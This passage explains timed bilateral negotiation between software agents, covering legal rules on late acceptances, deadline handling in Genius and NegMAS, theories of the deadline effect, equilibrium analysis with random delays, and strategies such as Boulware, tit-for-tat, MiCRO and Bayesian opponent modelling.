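| Arrival at the referee | 59.7 | Yes | Both, until the referee reports |

A confirmation from the seller's program would not solve the problem before the deadline, because it too would take time to arrive, and the seller's program would not know whether it had arrived.

Each rule also depends on one agent's honesty. If sending counts, the buyer's program could accept at 60.3 and write 59.9 on the message. If arrival at the other agent counts, a seller who has just heard from a keener customer could claim that the acceptance came late. A referee has no stake in the sale, and its clock is the only one that matters.

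Even with an honest referee, an agent that waits risks having its message arrive after the deadline. Suppose a message to the referee is equally likely to take any time between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds. An acceptance sent at 59.5 then has a 30 percent chance of arriving in time. A purchase at $9,500 is worth 1.5 to the buyer, so this attempt is worth 0.45 on average. If the buyer's program had accepted as soon as the offer came in, at 58.8, the acceptance would certainly have arrived in time. The seller's program took a similar risk by waiting until 58.0 to make its offer. If that offer had taken 1.2 seconds to arrive, even an immediate acceptance would have had only a 60 percent chance of arriving in time.

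### Letters, telexes and the sales convention

Merchants who traded by post faced the same problem, with delays of days. In the English case *Adams v Lindsell* (1818), wool dealers wrote to some manufacturers on 2 September 1817, offering them fleeces and asking for an answer by post. The dealers misaddressed the letter, so it arrived only on the evening of 5 September. The manufacturers posted their acceptance that evening, but it arrived on 9 September, the day after the dealers had sold the wool to somebody else.

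The court sided with the manufacturers. The judges reasoned that if an acceptance had no effect until it arrived, the manufacturers should not be bound either until they heard that it had arrived, and this could go on forever. Later courts developed the decision into the postal rule, under which an acceptance by letter takes effect when it is posted. In *Household Fire Insurance v Grant* (1879), the Court of Appeal applied the rule to a letter that never arrived.

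In *Entores v Miles Far East Corporation* (1955), the Court of Appeal refused to extend the postal rule to telex and held that an acceptance by telex takes effect when it arrives. Lord Justice Denning pointed out that people using a telephone or a telex machine usually notice at once if a message has not got through, and can repeat it. The buyer's program, unlike a telex operator, cannot find out before the deadline whether its message arrived.

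Under article 18 of the UN sales convention, too, an acceptance generally takes effect when it reaches the person who made the offer, and it must arrive by any deadline that person has set. The convention still protects the accepting side in two ways. The other side cannot revoke its offer once the acceptance has been sent. And under article 21, a written acceptance that arrives late still counts if it would have arrived on time with normal transmission, unless the person who made the offer promptly objects.

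Suppose messages between the two programs normally take 0.4 seconds. The acceptance sent at 59.5 would normally have arrived at 59.9, so under article 21 the car would be sold unless the seller objected. This rule would be awkward to automate. Somebody would have to decide what a normal delay is, and the result would stay open for a while after the deadline. The seller could also keep or drop the deal depending on whether a better one had come along.

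### How negotiation software keeps time

In Genius and NegMAS, a central program passes the moves between the agents and keeps the time, so an acceptance counts only if it reaches that program before the deadline. According to TU Delft's documentation, a Genius negotiation under the alternating-offers protocol continues until all the agents have accepted the latest offer or the deadline comes.

The user can usually set the deadline in either seconds or rounds. TU Delft's *Session*, the form for starting a negotiation in the web-based GeniusWeb, offers both. NegMAS's *Negotiation Mechanisms* lists a maximum number of rounds and limits in seconds for the whole negotiation and for each round. A round in NegMAS normally includes a move by every agent. If the user sets limits in both rounds and seconds, the negotiation ends when it reaches either one.

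NegMAS calls an agent's program when it is that agent's turn and waits for the answer. The agent must answer before the negotiation ends, the round ends or its own time allowance runs out, whichever comes first. In the car sale, NegMAS would call the buyer's program at 58.8 and give it 1.2 seconds. An acceptance at 59.5 would make a deal. If the program had not answered by 60.0, NegMAS would end the negotiation as timed out. Both sides would then get their reservation values, so a slow agent also deprives the other side of the deal.

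These time limits do not always apply. If the user sets only a round limit, NegMAS waits indefinitely for each answer, so an agent that never answers stalls the negotiation forever. An optional setting, which NegMAS switches on for debugging, also removes the limit on single calls. NegMAS checks the overall deadline only at the start of a round, so under this setting an agent called at 59 seconds could accept at 64 and still get the deal, unless the user has also limited the length of a round.

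NegMAS's developers have since added a way to run negotiations that kills any that get stuck in an endless loop. Version 0.16.0, which NegMAS's *History* lists as still in development, adds a second way for agents that spend most of their time waiting for outside services, such as language models. This second way cannot kill a stuck negotiation, so the agents' programmers have to set a time limit on calls to those services themselves.

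Every GeniusWeb session has a termination time, even if its deadline is set in rounds, and the server can shut down an agent's program at that time to free the machine. In a code comment, TU Delft's programmers write that the protocol should always check its own clock, because agents may ignore the deadline or cheat.

Both platforms also convert the time to a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, so that an agent can use the same strategy in a ten-second negotiation and a thousand-round one. Their results can differ when a session has two limits. Suppose a session is limited to 100 rounds and 60 seconds, and the agents have used 50 rounds and 45 seconds. In the round-based version of GeniusWeb, TU Delft's code gives the progress as 0.5, the share of rounds used, and an agent has to check the termination time separately. NegMAS gives the larger of the two shares, which is 0.75. An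 agent that relies only on the GeniusWeb value and waits for the last tenth of the scale before conceding could run out of time first.

The scales also differ slightly in short negotiations. With a four-round limit, the rounds start at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in GeniusWeb and at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in NegMAS. An agent that lowers its demands as the number rises would ask for less in its first NegMAS round than in its first GeniusWeb round. With 100 rounds the difference is negligible.

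Agents may also not be told every limit the platform enforces. NegMAS can run agents written for Genius, but if the user limits both rounds and seconds, such an agent is told only the limit in seconds and may still be holding out when the rounds run out. The user can also set a limit in seconds that no agent can see, or have the negotiation end at random with a given probability per round or per second. One code example for NegMAS sets the hidden limit to "True" instead of a number. Python treats "True" as 1, so if NegMAS reads it as a number of seconds, the negotiation would end after one second.

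### Why people agree at the last minute

Human bargainers often settle just before a deadline. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988), pairs of people bargained anonymously through computers over how to divide a set of lottery tickets, and neither got any if they ran out of time. Agreements were concentrated in the final seconds, and this pattern was much less sensitive to the details of the game than other aspects of the outcome were.

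Lawsuits show the same pattern. In one sample that Williams (1983) studied, 70 percent of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of trial. This evidence is weaker than the laboratory evidence because lawyers also learn more about a case as the trial approaches and might settle late for that reason. The laboratory participants learned nothing new about the lottery tickets while they waited.

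Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, varied the time pressure on participants in a game designed to make a split of two thirds to one third a natural reference point. First proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar across the levels of pressure. A tighter deadline therefore seems to have little effect on the terms people ask for and agree on, at least in this kind of game.

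Software agents can also agree late if their programmers make them hold out, as the competition agents in Festen's test of voting protocols did. Late agreements are riskier for programs that communicate over a network, because a slow message near the deadline can make them lose the deal.

The harder task for a theory of the deadline effect is to explain why people wait. If both sides could work out who will make the last useful proposal, they could agree on the resulting terms at the start.

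One possible reason is optimism. In *Optimism Deadline Effect and Stochastic Deadlines*, the parties wait because each overestimates its own bargaining power. Suppose the car's seller and buyer each expect to make the final proposal. The seller expects a price close to $11,000, and the buyer expects one close to $7,000. If neither loses anything by waiting, no price today is one that both would prefer to waiting. At the deadline, one of them turns out to be wrong and accepts the other's terms.

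Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, attributes the delay to reputation. Some negotiators in his model are obstinate and never reduce their demands. A rational seller can gain by imitating them, because a buyer who believes the seller will never lower the price has a reason to give in. Conceding early would reveal that the seller is not obstinate. Both sides therefore hold out, although they do not know exactly when the deadline will come and may miss it.

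The optimism model no longer produces a deadline effect if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers as often as they like, but in Fanning's model agreements still cluster before an uncertain deadline. An experiment in which talks ended at a random time could help tell the two theories apart. Participants would have to be able to exchange offers very quickly, though, and the result might depend on how widely the possible ending times were spread.

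## The timed negotiation as a game with many equilibria

With a round limit, Alice and Bob could work backwards from the last move to find out where they would eat, but when there is a clock and message delays are unpredictable, they can't know in advance which move will be last. De Jonge still treats the timed negotiation as a game, with the two agents and a third player called nature, the game theorists' name for chance. Nature has no aims and only draws the delay after each move. Agent 1 moves, nature draws a delay, agent 2 moves, nature draws another delay, and so on. A legal history records this sequence of moves and delays, so it is the record of one play of the game.

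A strategy assigns a move to every observed history after which it is the agent's turn. It cannot depend on delays, because the agent does not observe them. In the car sale with the 60-second deadline, the buyer's program received the $9,500 offer at 58.8 seconds. The seller's program may have sent it at 58.0 with a delay of 0.8 seconds or at 57.9 with a delay of 0.9, and the buyer's strategy must give the same reply in both cases.

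Each move also includes the time at which the agent makes it. Accepting at 58.9 and accepting at 59.5 are different moves, and the later one is less likely to arrive in time. An agent can decide the time of its reply as soon as the other side's message arrives, because the agents take turns and nothing new can come in while it waits.

### Two kinds of ignorance

An agent has imperfect information if it does not see everything that happens during the game. Message delays cause this. An agent has incomplete information if it does not know some fact settled before the game began, such as the other side's utilities or reservation value. A buyer who knows that the seller can get $7,000 from a dealer, but cannot tell when the seller's messages left, has complete but imperfect information. A buyer who sees exact sending and arrival times but knows nothing about the dealer has perfect but incomplete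 information. Most negotiating programs have information that is both imperfect and incomplete.

In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to turn a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information. An extra random draw before the first move determines each agent's utilities, which only that agent learns. The buyer then needs a probability for every kind of seller it might face, and a program may have no good basis for these probabilities when the seller is unfamiliar.

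Both kinds of ignorance make the game hard to solve. An agent that does not know the other's utilities cannot calculate what the other would accept. If an agent does not see the delays, it does not know exactly which legal history it is in, so it can only choose the move that is best on average over the histories that fit what it has seen. The game is also hard to solve because agents can move at any instant, so there are infinitely many histories and backward induction has no fixed last move to start from.

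### Nearly every reasonable deal is an equilibrium outcome

Nash equilibria, by contrast, are numerous and easy to find. De Jonge's Theorem 4 shows that if the set of offers is finite and the deadline is late enough, every efficient offer that both agents prefer to no deal is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. An offer is efficient if no other offer is better for one agent without being worse for the other.

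Let x be any such offer. The proof has each agent refuse every offer worth less to it than x and accept every other offer. In the simplest version, each agent also proposes x whenever it has the turn, so the opener proposes x, the other agent accepts, and the talks end. Suppose Alice considers a different strategy while Bob keeps to this one.

1. If she accepts an offer from Bob, she gets x, because he never proposes anything else.
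2. If Bob accepts an offer from her, it is worth at least as much to him as x. Since x is efficient, that offer cannot be worth more to her than x.
3. If they fail to agree, she gets her reservation value, which is less than x is worth to her.

Alice therefore gains nothing by deviating alone, and by the same argument, neither does Bob. The deadline must leave enough time for the proposal and the acceptance to arrive, even if both messages are slow.

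The agents may need much more time if they do not begin with x. Suppose each agent proposes its favourite offer first, then works down its list until it reaches an offer worth as much to it as x. With Italian as x, Alice proposes Mexican, Bob proposes Chinese, Alice proposes Italian and Bob accepts. The method works for any finite list if there is time to reach the end of it. In the car sale, with prices in whole cents and $9,000 as x, the seller might start at $11,000 and the buyer at $7,000. They would need about 400,000 proposals, which would take more than nine days at two seconds each.

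For Alice and Bob, both Italian and Mexican are equilibrium outcomes. Chinese is also efficient, but it is not an equilibrium outcome because Alice would rather eat alone. For the car, as in the one-price game, every price strictly between $7,000 and $11,000 is an equilibrium outcome, a total of 399,999 prices in whole cents. Failure is also an equilibrium outcome. If the seller refuses every offer and always asks for more than $11,000, while the buyer refuses every offer and always proposes less than $7,000, neither can get a worthwhile deal by changing strategy alone.

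Two agents may also follow different equilibria. If the seller holds out for $10,000 under one equilibrium and the buyer holds out for $8,000 under another, they reach no deal. The theorem shows that two strategies can form an equilibrium, but it does not explain how programs written by different people would come to use a matching pair.

### A refusal that nobody would carry out

Many of these equilibria also depend on threats that are not credible. In the one that leads to Mexican food, Alice refuses anything worth less than 5 to her, including Italian, which is worth 4. Suppose the deadline is 60 seconds, every message takes exactly half a second, and an acceptance must arrive before the deadline to count.

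Alice proposes Mexican early. Bob waits until 58.9 to propose Italian, and his offer reaches her at 59.4. If she accepts at once, her acceptance arrives at 59.9. If she proposes Mexican again, her message also arrives at about 59.9, but Bob's acceptance could not reach her before 60.4. She must therefore choose between Italian, worth 4 to her, and eating alone, worth 3. Under her strategy she refuses, but she would do better to accept. Bob knows this, so he waits and gets 4 instead of the 3 he would have got by accepting Mexican at the start.

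Alice's mistake was to give up the turn. If she had stayed silent until 58.9 and then proposed Mexican, Bob would have had to choose between Mexican and eating alone. With known delays, known utilities and no penalty for waiting, the opener can keep the turn until there is time for only one proposal and one acceptance. That makes the game equivalent to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the seller of the car would get nearly all of the $4,000 gain.

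Bob's plan is riskier if delays vary. Suppose each message is equally likely to take any time between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds, and he proposes Italian at 58.4. Alice receives the proposal with between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds left. Even with 1.4 seconds left, there is only a 50 percent chance that a counter-proposal and Bob's acceptance of it would both arrive in time, so she does at least as well by accepting. Her acceptance arrives before the deadline 68 percent of the time. Bob's average utility is 0.68 × 4 + 0.32 × 2 = 3.36. The late proposal is still worthwhile for him, even though they both eat alone in almost a third of cases.

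Refusing a last-minute offer can make sense if the responder does not know that it is the last minute. The game with an absentminded responder in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* has three kinds of equilibrium when the parties are patient. In the first, the proposer always makes the greedy offer and the responder accepts. In the second, the proposer always makes the fair offer, because the responder would assume an unexpected greedy offer was an early one and refuse it. In the third, both parties choose partly at random. The responder accepts a greedy offer two thirds of the time, which makes the proposer indifferent in the final period between a sure half of the pie and a two-thirds chance of three quarters. The first offer therefore fails a third of the time, however many periods there are. With two periods and no discounting, the talks end without a deal in one case in fifteen.

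Alice's program can read the time from its clock, so this argument does not help in its case. The argument applies better to organisations. The paper's example is a prosecutor's office in which different attorneys handle successive stages of a plea bargain and may not know what their colleagues have already turned down.

### Random delays and missed deadlines

Economists have solved several bargaining models with free timing by making stronger assumptions than those in de Jonge's game. The model closest to his protocol is in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993), which was written to explain the deadline effect and the rejected proposals that often come before it. Players can put off making an offer, but they do not fully control when it arrives, because each offer is delayed by a random time drawn uniformly from a fixed range.

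Ma and Manove look for a symmetric Markov-perfect equilibrium. "Markov" means that a player's move depends only on the present situation, such as the time left and the offer on the table, not on how the talks got there. "Perfect" means the same as in "subgame-perfect", so it rules out threats like Alice's. "Symmetric" means that both players would behave the same way in the same position, so neither has a reputation for being tougher. This equilibrium is unique except in some exceptional situations. In it, the players stall early on, then make and reject offers, and agree late if they agree at all. They miss the deadline with positive probability, and the expected division is close to even.

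A simplified case shows where these results come from. Suppose an offer is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 1 second, acceptances arrive instantly, waiting costs nothing, and both sides know the size of the gain. Let v be the share that the agent with the turn can expect on average when τ seconds remain, with τ well below 1. If it offers the other agent v, the other has no reason to refuse, because a counteroffer made with less time left would bring it no more than v on average. The offer arrives in time with probability τ, and the proposer then keeps 1 − v. So v = τ × (1 − v), which gives v = τ / (1 + τ).

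| Seconds left | Share offered | Proposer's average share | Other agent's average share | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.321 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.430 | 0.524 | 0.441 | 3.5% |

The formula holds with up to about 0.755 seconds left. With more time, the proposer does better to offer 43 percent and risk a refusal, since a refusal still leaves time for another attempt. With more than a second left, it does best to wait until exactly one second remains, because an earlier offer would be more likely to arrive while the other agent still had time to refuse it and make its own proposal.

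In the car sale, the seller's program would stay silent until 59.0 and then ask for $9,279. If the message takes more than about a quarter of a second, the buyer accepts. If it arrives sooner, the buyer refuses and proposes $8,721, and the seller decides in the same way. On average, the seller gains about $2,090 and the buyer about $1,760. With random delays, holding the turn is worth much less than the whole gain, because the proposer can no longer time its offer to arrive at the last useful moment.

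The model produces stalling, refusals, late agreement and missed deadlines without any private information or irrational behaviour. An earlier version, *Bargaining with Deadlines and Random Delays* (Ma and Manove, 1990), had random delays in both the transmission and the consideration of offers. It also produced rejected early offers, late agreements and missed deadlines, so these predictions do not seem to depend on exactly where the delay occurs. The numerical predictions are less robust, because real networks usually deliver most messages quickly and a few very slowly. A program that plans for a firm maximum delay may sometimes lose a deal it was sure of.

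### Offers at random moments

The kind of randomness makes a large difference. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining*, also impose a deadline, but their players can make offers only at random times. Expected payoffs in Markov-perfect equilibrium are again unique. Other subgame-perfect equilibria can exist without the Markov requirement, but Ambrus and Lu show that only the Markov-perfect ones resemble equilibria of similar games played in small time steps. This is a reason to disregard the other equilibria, because a computer's clock also advances in steps.

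According to an abstract of an earlier version, *A Continuous Model of Multilateral Bargaining with Random Arrival Times*, bargaining in which everybody must agree has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, and each player's expected share is proportional to how often it gets the chance to propose. Suppose the buyer of the car gets two chances a minute on average, the seller gets one, and a minute remains. The probability that neither gets a chance, and the gain is lost, is about 5 percent. If delay doesn't reduce the gain, the buyer can expect about 63 percent of it and the seller 32 percent.

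The players in this example agree at the first opportunity. Another chance may never come, so the proposer can offer the other player exactly what that player would expect from waiting and still keep more than its own expected payoff from waiting. The deadline can end the talks without a deal, but it gives nobody a reason to stall. In Ma and Manove's model, by contrast, an agent can choose to delay its offer, and this pushes agreement towards the deadline.

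### Choosing when to speak

Perry and Reny (1993), in *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers*, drop the fixed turns from Rubinstein's game. Players make offers whenever they wish, or not at all. The only restriction is that a player must wait a fixed time between offers. During that wait the other player can accept or make its own offer, so the restriction partly replaces the fixed turns.

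If the players can react to each other's offers almost instantly, every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to an outcome like Rubinstein's, without delay. If reacting takes time, some delay is possible in equilibrium, and the possible delay grows without limit as reactions become slower. Rubinstein's prediction of a prompt agreement therefore requires quick replies but not strict turns. Two programs that answer in milliseconds come close to meeting this condition, unlike two companies whose negotiators must consult a board before each reply.

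Like Rubinstein's model, the game has no deadline, so it yields no predictions about missed deadlines. Its delays also have a different cause from those in Ma and Manove's model, where players wait until the deadline is near.

Smith and Stacchetti (2005), in *Aspirational Bargaining*, remove even the fixed wait. Two impatient players who know each other's preferences can make any offer at any time. To keep the analysis manageable, Smith and Stacchetti consider only equilibria in which the players' behaviour depends on their aspiration values, the payoffs they currently expect from the talks. This is again a Markov condition added to subgame perfection. A model with so much freedom of timing needs some such restriction on strategies to give usable predictions.

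### Uncertain deadlines and lasting advantages

Optimism, like random delays, can produce late agreements in a solvable model. Optimism alone produces no deadline effect if the deadline is random and offers are very frequent, but Simsek and Yildiz (2009) found in *Durable Bargaining Power and Stochastic Deadlines* that the effect returns if bargaining power changes slowly enough. They define a player's bargaining power as the player's share of what the two sides would save by agreeing now instead of waiting.

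At each moment, the parties compare the gain from trading now with what they jointly expect from waiting, discounted for the passage of time and for the chance that the deadline arrives first. Suppose the seller and the buyer each expect 80 percent of the gain if they wait, for a total of 160 percent. If the combined discount factor for the wait is 0.9, they need 144 percent of the gain between them to settle now, and no price can give them that. If the deadline becomes so likely that the factor falls to 0.6, they need only 96 percent, and they settle.

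The parties in this model usually agree just before the deadline and occasionally miss it. They delay longer when they are more optimistic and when the deadline is easier to predict. A mediator who thinks optimism is causing the delay could make the deadline less certain, or set it for a period in which the balance of power is likely to keep shifting. Neither measure would help much against the stalling in Ma and Manove's model, where the players are not overoptimistic.

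## How agents use the history to choose their next offer

A full strategy for the timed game must specify a move for every observed history, and there are far too many histories to list. Equilibrium analysis gives little guidance, because nearly every reasonable deal is the outcome of some equilibrium. Negotiating programs therefore calculate the next offer from a small part of the history, such as the current time or the other side's last two offers.

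### The clock alone

The simplest agents ignore the other side's offers when they choose their own. Such an agent has an aspiration level, the lowest utility it is currently willing to propose or accept, and lowers it as the deadline approaches. Faratin and colleagues described a family of these agents in 1998. Their rule amounts to

f(t) = M − (M − m) × (t / T)^(1/β),

where f(t) is the aspiration level at time t, M is the utility of the agent's best offer, m is the lowest utility it would ever settle for, and β sets the shape of the curve. On its turn, the agent proposes an offer worth f(t) or as close to it as possible.

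Suppose the seller of the car uses this rule with a deadline of 60 seconds, starting at $11,000 and ending at $7,000.

| Seconds | Price with β = 0.2 | Price with β = 1 | Price with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 15 | $10,996 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 30 | $10,875 | $9,000 | $8,172 |
| 45 | $10,051 | $8,000 | $7,536 |
| 54 | $8,638 | $7,400 | $7,205 |
| 60 | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |

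Researchers call an agent with β below 1 a Boulware agent and an agent with β above 1 a Conceder. The name Boulware comes from a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it offers. The three copies in the first test of the voting protocols were Conceders with β = 2.

Now suppose the buyer uses the same rule in reverse, raising its offer from $7,000 to $11,000, and messages arrive quickly. If both agents use β = 0.2, their prices meet at $9,000 after about 52 seconds. If both use β = 2, they meet at the same price after 15 seconds. If the seller uses 0.2 and the buyer uses 2, they meet after about 42 seconds at roughly $10,340, so the firmer agent gets most of the gain. Two very firm agents can fail to reach a deal. If both use β = 0.02, their prices would not meet until 59.2 seconds, and an acceptance that took a second to arrive would come after the deadline.

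Nothing the buyer does changes the seller's price under this rule. A buyer who worked out the curve could wait until the last moment and pay little more than $7,000.

### The other side's latest offers

A tit-for-tat agent, which also goes back to Faratin and colleagues, tries to match the size of each concession the other agent makes. If the buyer raises its offer from $8,000 to $8,400, the seller comes down from $10,000 to $9,600. The agent needs only the last two offers it received and its own last offer. It can't take advantage of an opponent that concedes too much, but it concedes nothing to one that refuses to move.

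This works well for a price, because every dollar the buyer gives up goes to the seller. With bundles, the agent can measure the other side's concession only in its own utility. For example, suppose Ana cares mostly about the film and Ben mostly about the time. Ben first offers his own favourite film and time, worth 1 to him and 0.1 to Ana. He then offers his favourite film at Ana's favourite time, worth 0.4 to each of them. Ben has given up 0.6, but Ana measures a concession of 0.3.

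Ana opened with her own favourites, worth 1 to her and 0.2 to Ben, so she now looks for an offer worth 0.7 to her. If she picks the compromise film at her favourite time, Ben gets 0.3 and measures a concession of only 0.1. If she picks her favourite film at Ben's favourite time, she gives up the same amount but he measures a concession of 0.6. Tit-for-tat alone gives her no reason to prefer the second offer, though it is better for Ben, and the talks may slow down a lot if she makes the first.

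An agent can avoid the problem by measuring its partner's concessions in the partner's own utility, but it must then estimate the partner's preferences. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a language-model agent that does this. The agent judges its partner's stance from the change in the partner's score between the partner's two latest offers.

### The number of different offers

*An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (De Jonge, 2022) introduced MiCRO ("Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers"), a strategy that chooses offers without measuring concessions. MiCRO ranks every possible offer from best to worst for itself. On each turn it compares m, the number of different offers it has made, with n, the number of different offers it has received. If m is no larger than n and the next offer on its list is worth at least its reservation value, it proposes that offer. Otherwise it repeats one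 of its earlier offers at random.

Suppose Ana uses MiCRO and makes the first offer. Her list begins A1, A2, A3, and Ben's offers B1 and B2 are too poor for her to accept.

| Move | Agent | Offer | Ana's counts before her move | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | A1 | m = 0, n = 0 | Equal, so she makes a new offer |
| 2 | Ben | B1 | | |
| 3 | Ana | A2 | m = 1, n = 1 | Equal, so she makes a new offer |
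| 4 | Ben | B1 again | | |
| 5 | Ana | A1 or A2 | m = 2, n = 1 | She is ahead, so she repeats |
| 6 | Ben | B2 | | |

If a seventh move is allowed, Ana proposes A3 because both counts are now 2, even if B2 is worse for her than B1. Ana does not know Ben's utilities, and B2 may be worse for him than B1, so MiCRO counts it as a concession. When MiCRO concedes, it makes the smallest possible concession. It ignores the times and order of the offers, and it needs a ranking of the offers but not their utilities.

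De Jonge ran MiCRO against the best agents from four editions of ANAC on the Genius platform, with a deadline of 180 seconds. Every pair of agents met at least three times in each scenario. The table shows average utilities, first including sessions between two copies of the same agent and then excluding them.

| Rivals | Scenarios | MiCRO and best rival, all sessions | MiCRO and best rival, without copies |
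|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 of 2012 | 9 | 0.689 and 0.66 | 0.663 and 0.66 |
| Top 3 of 2013 | 18 | 0.68 and 0.65 | 0.66 and 0.64 |
| Top 3 of 2018 | 18 | 0.667 and 0.654 | 0.641 and 0.636 |
| Top 3 of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

De Jonge concludes that MiCRO "clearly outperforms" the top agents, a stronger claim than these numbers support. Much of its lead comes from sessions between two copies of MiCRO, which reach good deals for both. Without those sessions, the 2012 and 2019 results are ties. The agents from 2018 and 2019 were also at a disadvantage, since their programmers wrote them for negotiations among several parties and for partly known preferences. Still, MiCRO only counts offers, and on average it did at least as well as each of its rivals, which used elaborate methods to model their opponents.

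De Jonge also treated the choice of agent as a game, in which each player picks an agent and receives that agent's average score. In all four experiments, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to pick MiCRO. Among the 2018 agents, for example, MiCRO scores 0.745 against itself, and no other agent scores more than 0.686 against it. In that experiment, it is also an equilibrium for both players to pick Beta One, but each then receives only 0.708.

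Although MiCRO concedes in small steps, two copies of it always agreed within 80 seconds in the largest scenario, which has 390,625 possible offers. They are fast because they spend no time modelling each other. A round limit would restrict them much more, since with 40 moves in total, each agent could go at most 20 offers down its list.

### Why counting works so well in the competition

Two MiCRO agents go down their lists in step and agree around the point where their sets of acceptable offers first overlap. De Jonge calls each agent's lowest utility in this first overlap its balance value. He proved that MiCRO never agrees to less than its balance value if its opponent is consistent. Roughly, a consistent opponent never settles for something worse than an offer it has turned down unless it first reproposes that offer.

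The balance values are usually close to the Nash bargaining solution, a widely used standard of a good compromise. It is the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their reservation values. Both agents' balance values were within 0.1 of it in 29 of the 35 scenarios from the 2012 and 2013 competitions, and within 0.05 in 20 of them. De Jonge saw no obvious reason for this, but he showed that the match is exact when the Nash solution lies equally far down both agents' lists.

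In the dinner example, Alice and Bob rank the three cuisines in opposite orders, so if both use MiCRO, they settle on Italian, their shared second choice.

Adding two more Mexican restaurants can change where Alice and Bob eat, even if their tastes stay the same and neither cares which of the three they visit. Alice can propose a different Mexican restaurant on each of her first three turns. Bob counts each as a new offer and moves his own offer from Chinese to Italian. By her third proposal, the next offer on his list is Mexican, so he accepts.

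MiCRO's success therefore reflects the scenarios as much as the strategy. De Jonge concludes that researchers should stop relying on these scenarios, or at least compare any new agent with MiCRO. He intended MiCRO as a benchmark, not for practical use or for negotiations with people. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) extends it to more than two parties.

### Offers with their times

Most agents that have done well in ANAC assume that the other agent lowers its demands according to the time elapsed, estimate the best offer it will make before the deadline, and refuse to settle for less. Suppose the buyer of the car receives prices of $10,000 at 15 seconds and $9,000 at 30 seconds. A straight line through them reaches $7,000 at 60 seconds, so the buyer can hold out for a price only a little above that. The buyer needs the times as well as the prices, because the same two prices at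 50 and 55 seconds would point to a final price of about $8,000.

The method works if the seller concedes according to the clock. If both agents wait for the other to concede, neither does, and a firm clock-based agent gets the better deal against either of them. De Jonge describes the choice between adapting and holding firm as a chicken-and-egg problem. An adaptive agent can protect itself by setting a floor it will never go below, but the best floor depends on the other side's utilities, which the agent doesn't know.

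The times of offers can also help an agent estimate the other side's utility function. Bayesian learning starts with several possible utility functions, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that make the observed offers more likely. An offer alone does not show how much its sender values it, so the method needs an assumption about how demands change over time, usually that the other side asks for nearly everything at first and for less as the deadline approaches.

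Suppose Ana thinks Ben has one of two sets of weights, each equally likely. In the first, film has weight 0.2, cinema 0.2 and time 0.6, so he cares most about the time. In the second, film has weight 0.5, cinema 0.2 and time 0.3, so he cares most about the film. Ben proposes Ana's favourite film at his own favourite time, in the cinema they both like. This offer is worth 0.8 to him under the first set of weights and 0.5 under the second.

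With a deadline T of 60 seconds, Ana expects Ben to demand a utility of 1 − 0.5t/T at time t, give or take a spread of 0.1. The likelihood of an offer worth u to Ben, when the expected demand is d, is then proportional to

exp(−(u − d)² / (2 × 0.1²)).

To get the probability of the first set of weights, she divides its likelihood by the sum of the two likelihoods.

| Time of the offer | Expected demand | Likelihood if worth 0.8 | Likelihood if worth 0.5 | Probability that Ben cares mostly about the time |
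|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.882 | 0.044 | 0.95 |
| 42 | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.011 | 1 | 0.01 |

Ana can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same offer, depending on when it arrives. Halfway through, she expects Ben to be asking for about 0.75, so the offer is probably one he likes. At the deadline she expects him to be down to 0.5, so she concludes that he has made a large concession. Ana's program can stamp the offer only with its arrival time, so a one-second delay to an offer sent at 30 seconds would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.94. This error is small as long as delays are short compared with T.

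After each offer, the new probabilities become the starting point for the next calculation. Suppose that at 45 seconds, after his offer at 30 seconds, Ben proposes the compromise film at his favourite time. This is worth 0.9 to him under the first set of weights and 0.75 under the second. Both values are higher than the 0.625 Ana expects, but 0.9 is much further off, so the probability of the first set falls from 0.95 back to exactly 0.5. If Ben does care mostly about the time, he has undone everything Ana learned by asking for slightly more than before.

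Ben misleads Ana even more if he holds firm until the end. If he cares mostly about the time but first makes the 0.8 offer at 60 seconds, she becomes 99 percent sure of the opposite. A larger spread makes such mistakes less extreme but also makes sound evidence count for less. With a spread of 0.3, her probability that he cares mostly about the time would be 0.38 instead of 0.01 at 60 seconds, but only 0.58 instead of 0.95 at 30 seconds.

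Ana can use what she learns about Ben to propose the bundle he probably likes best among those worth the same to her. A tit-for-tat agent lacks this information. Whether the benefit justifies the computation is less clear. Competition entrants have tried Bayesian learning, Gaussian processes, wavelets and smoothing splines, but MiCRO's results suggest that none of these was necessary in the simple scenarios. De Jonge still considers modelling the opponent essential and argues that researchers need harder scenarios to show its value.

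### What learning agents keep

A reinforcement-learning agent plays many practice negotiations, receives a reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. It usually chooses its moves with a neural network that takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input. A negotiation history grows with every move, and the possible offers differ between scenarios, so the designer has to decide how to turn the history into such a list.

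In *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021), Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai give a neural network seven inputs: the share of time that has passed, and the agent's own utility for each side's last three offers. The network outputs the utility to ask for next, and the program finds the offer whose utility is closest to that number. The reward is the utility of the agreement, or −1 if there is none. Because offers are represented by the agent's own utility, a network trained on one scenario can negotiate in others.

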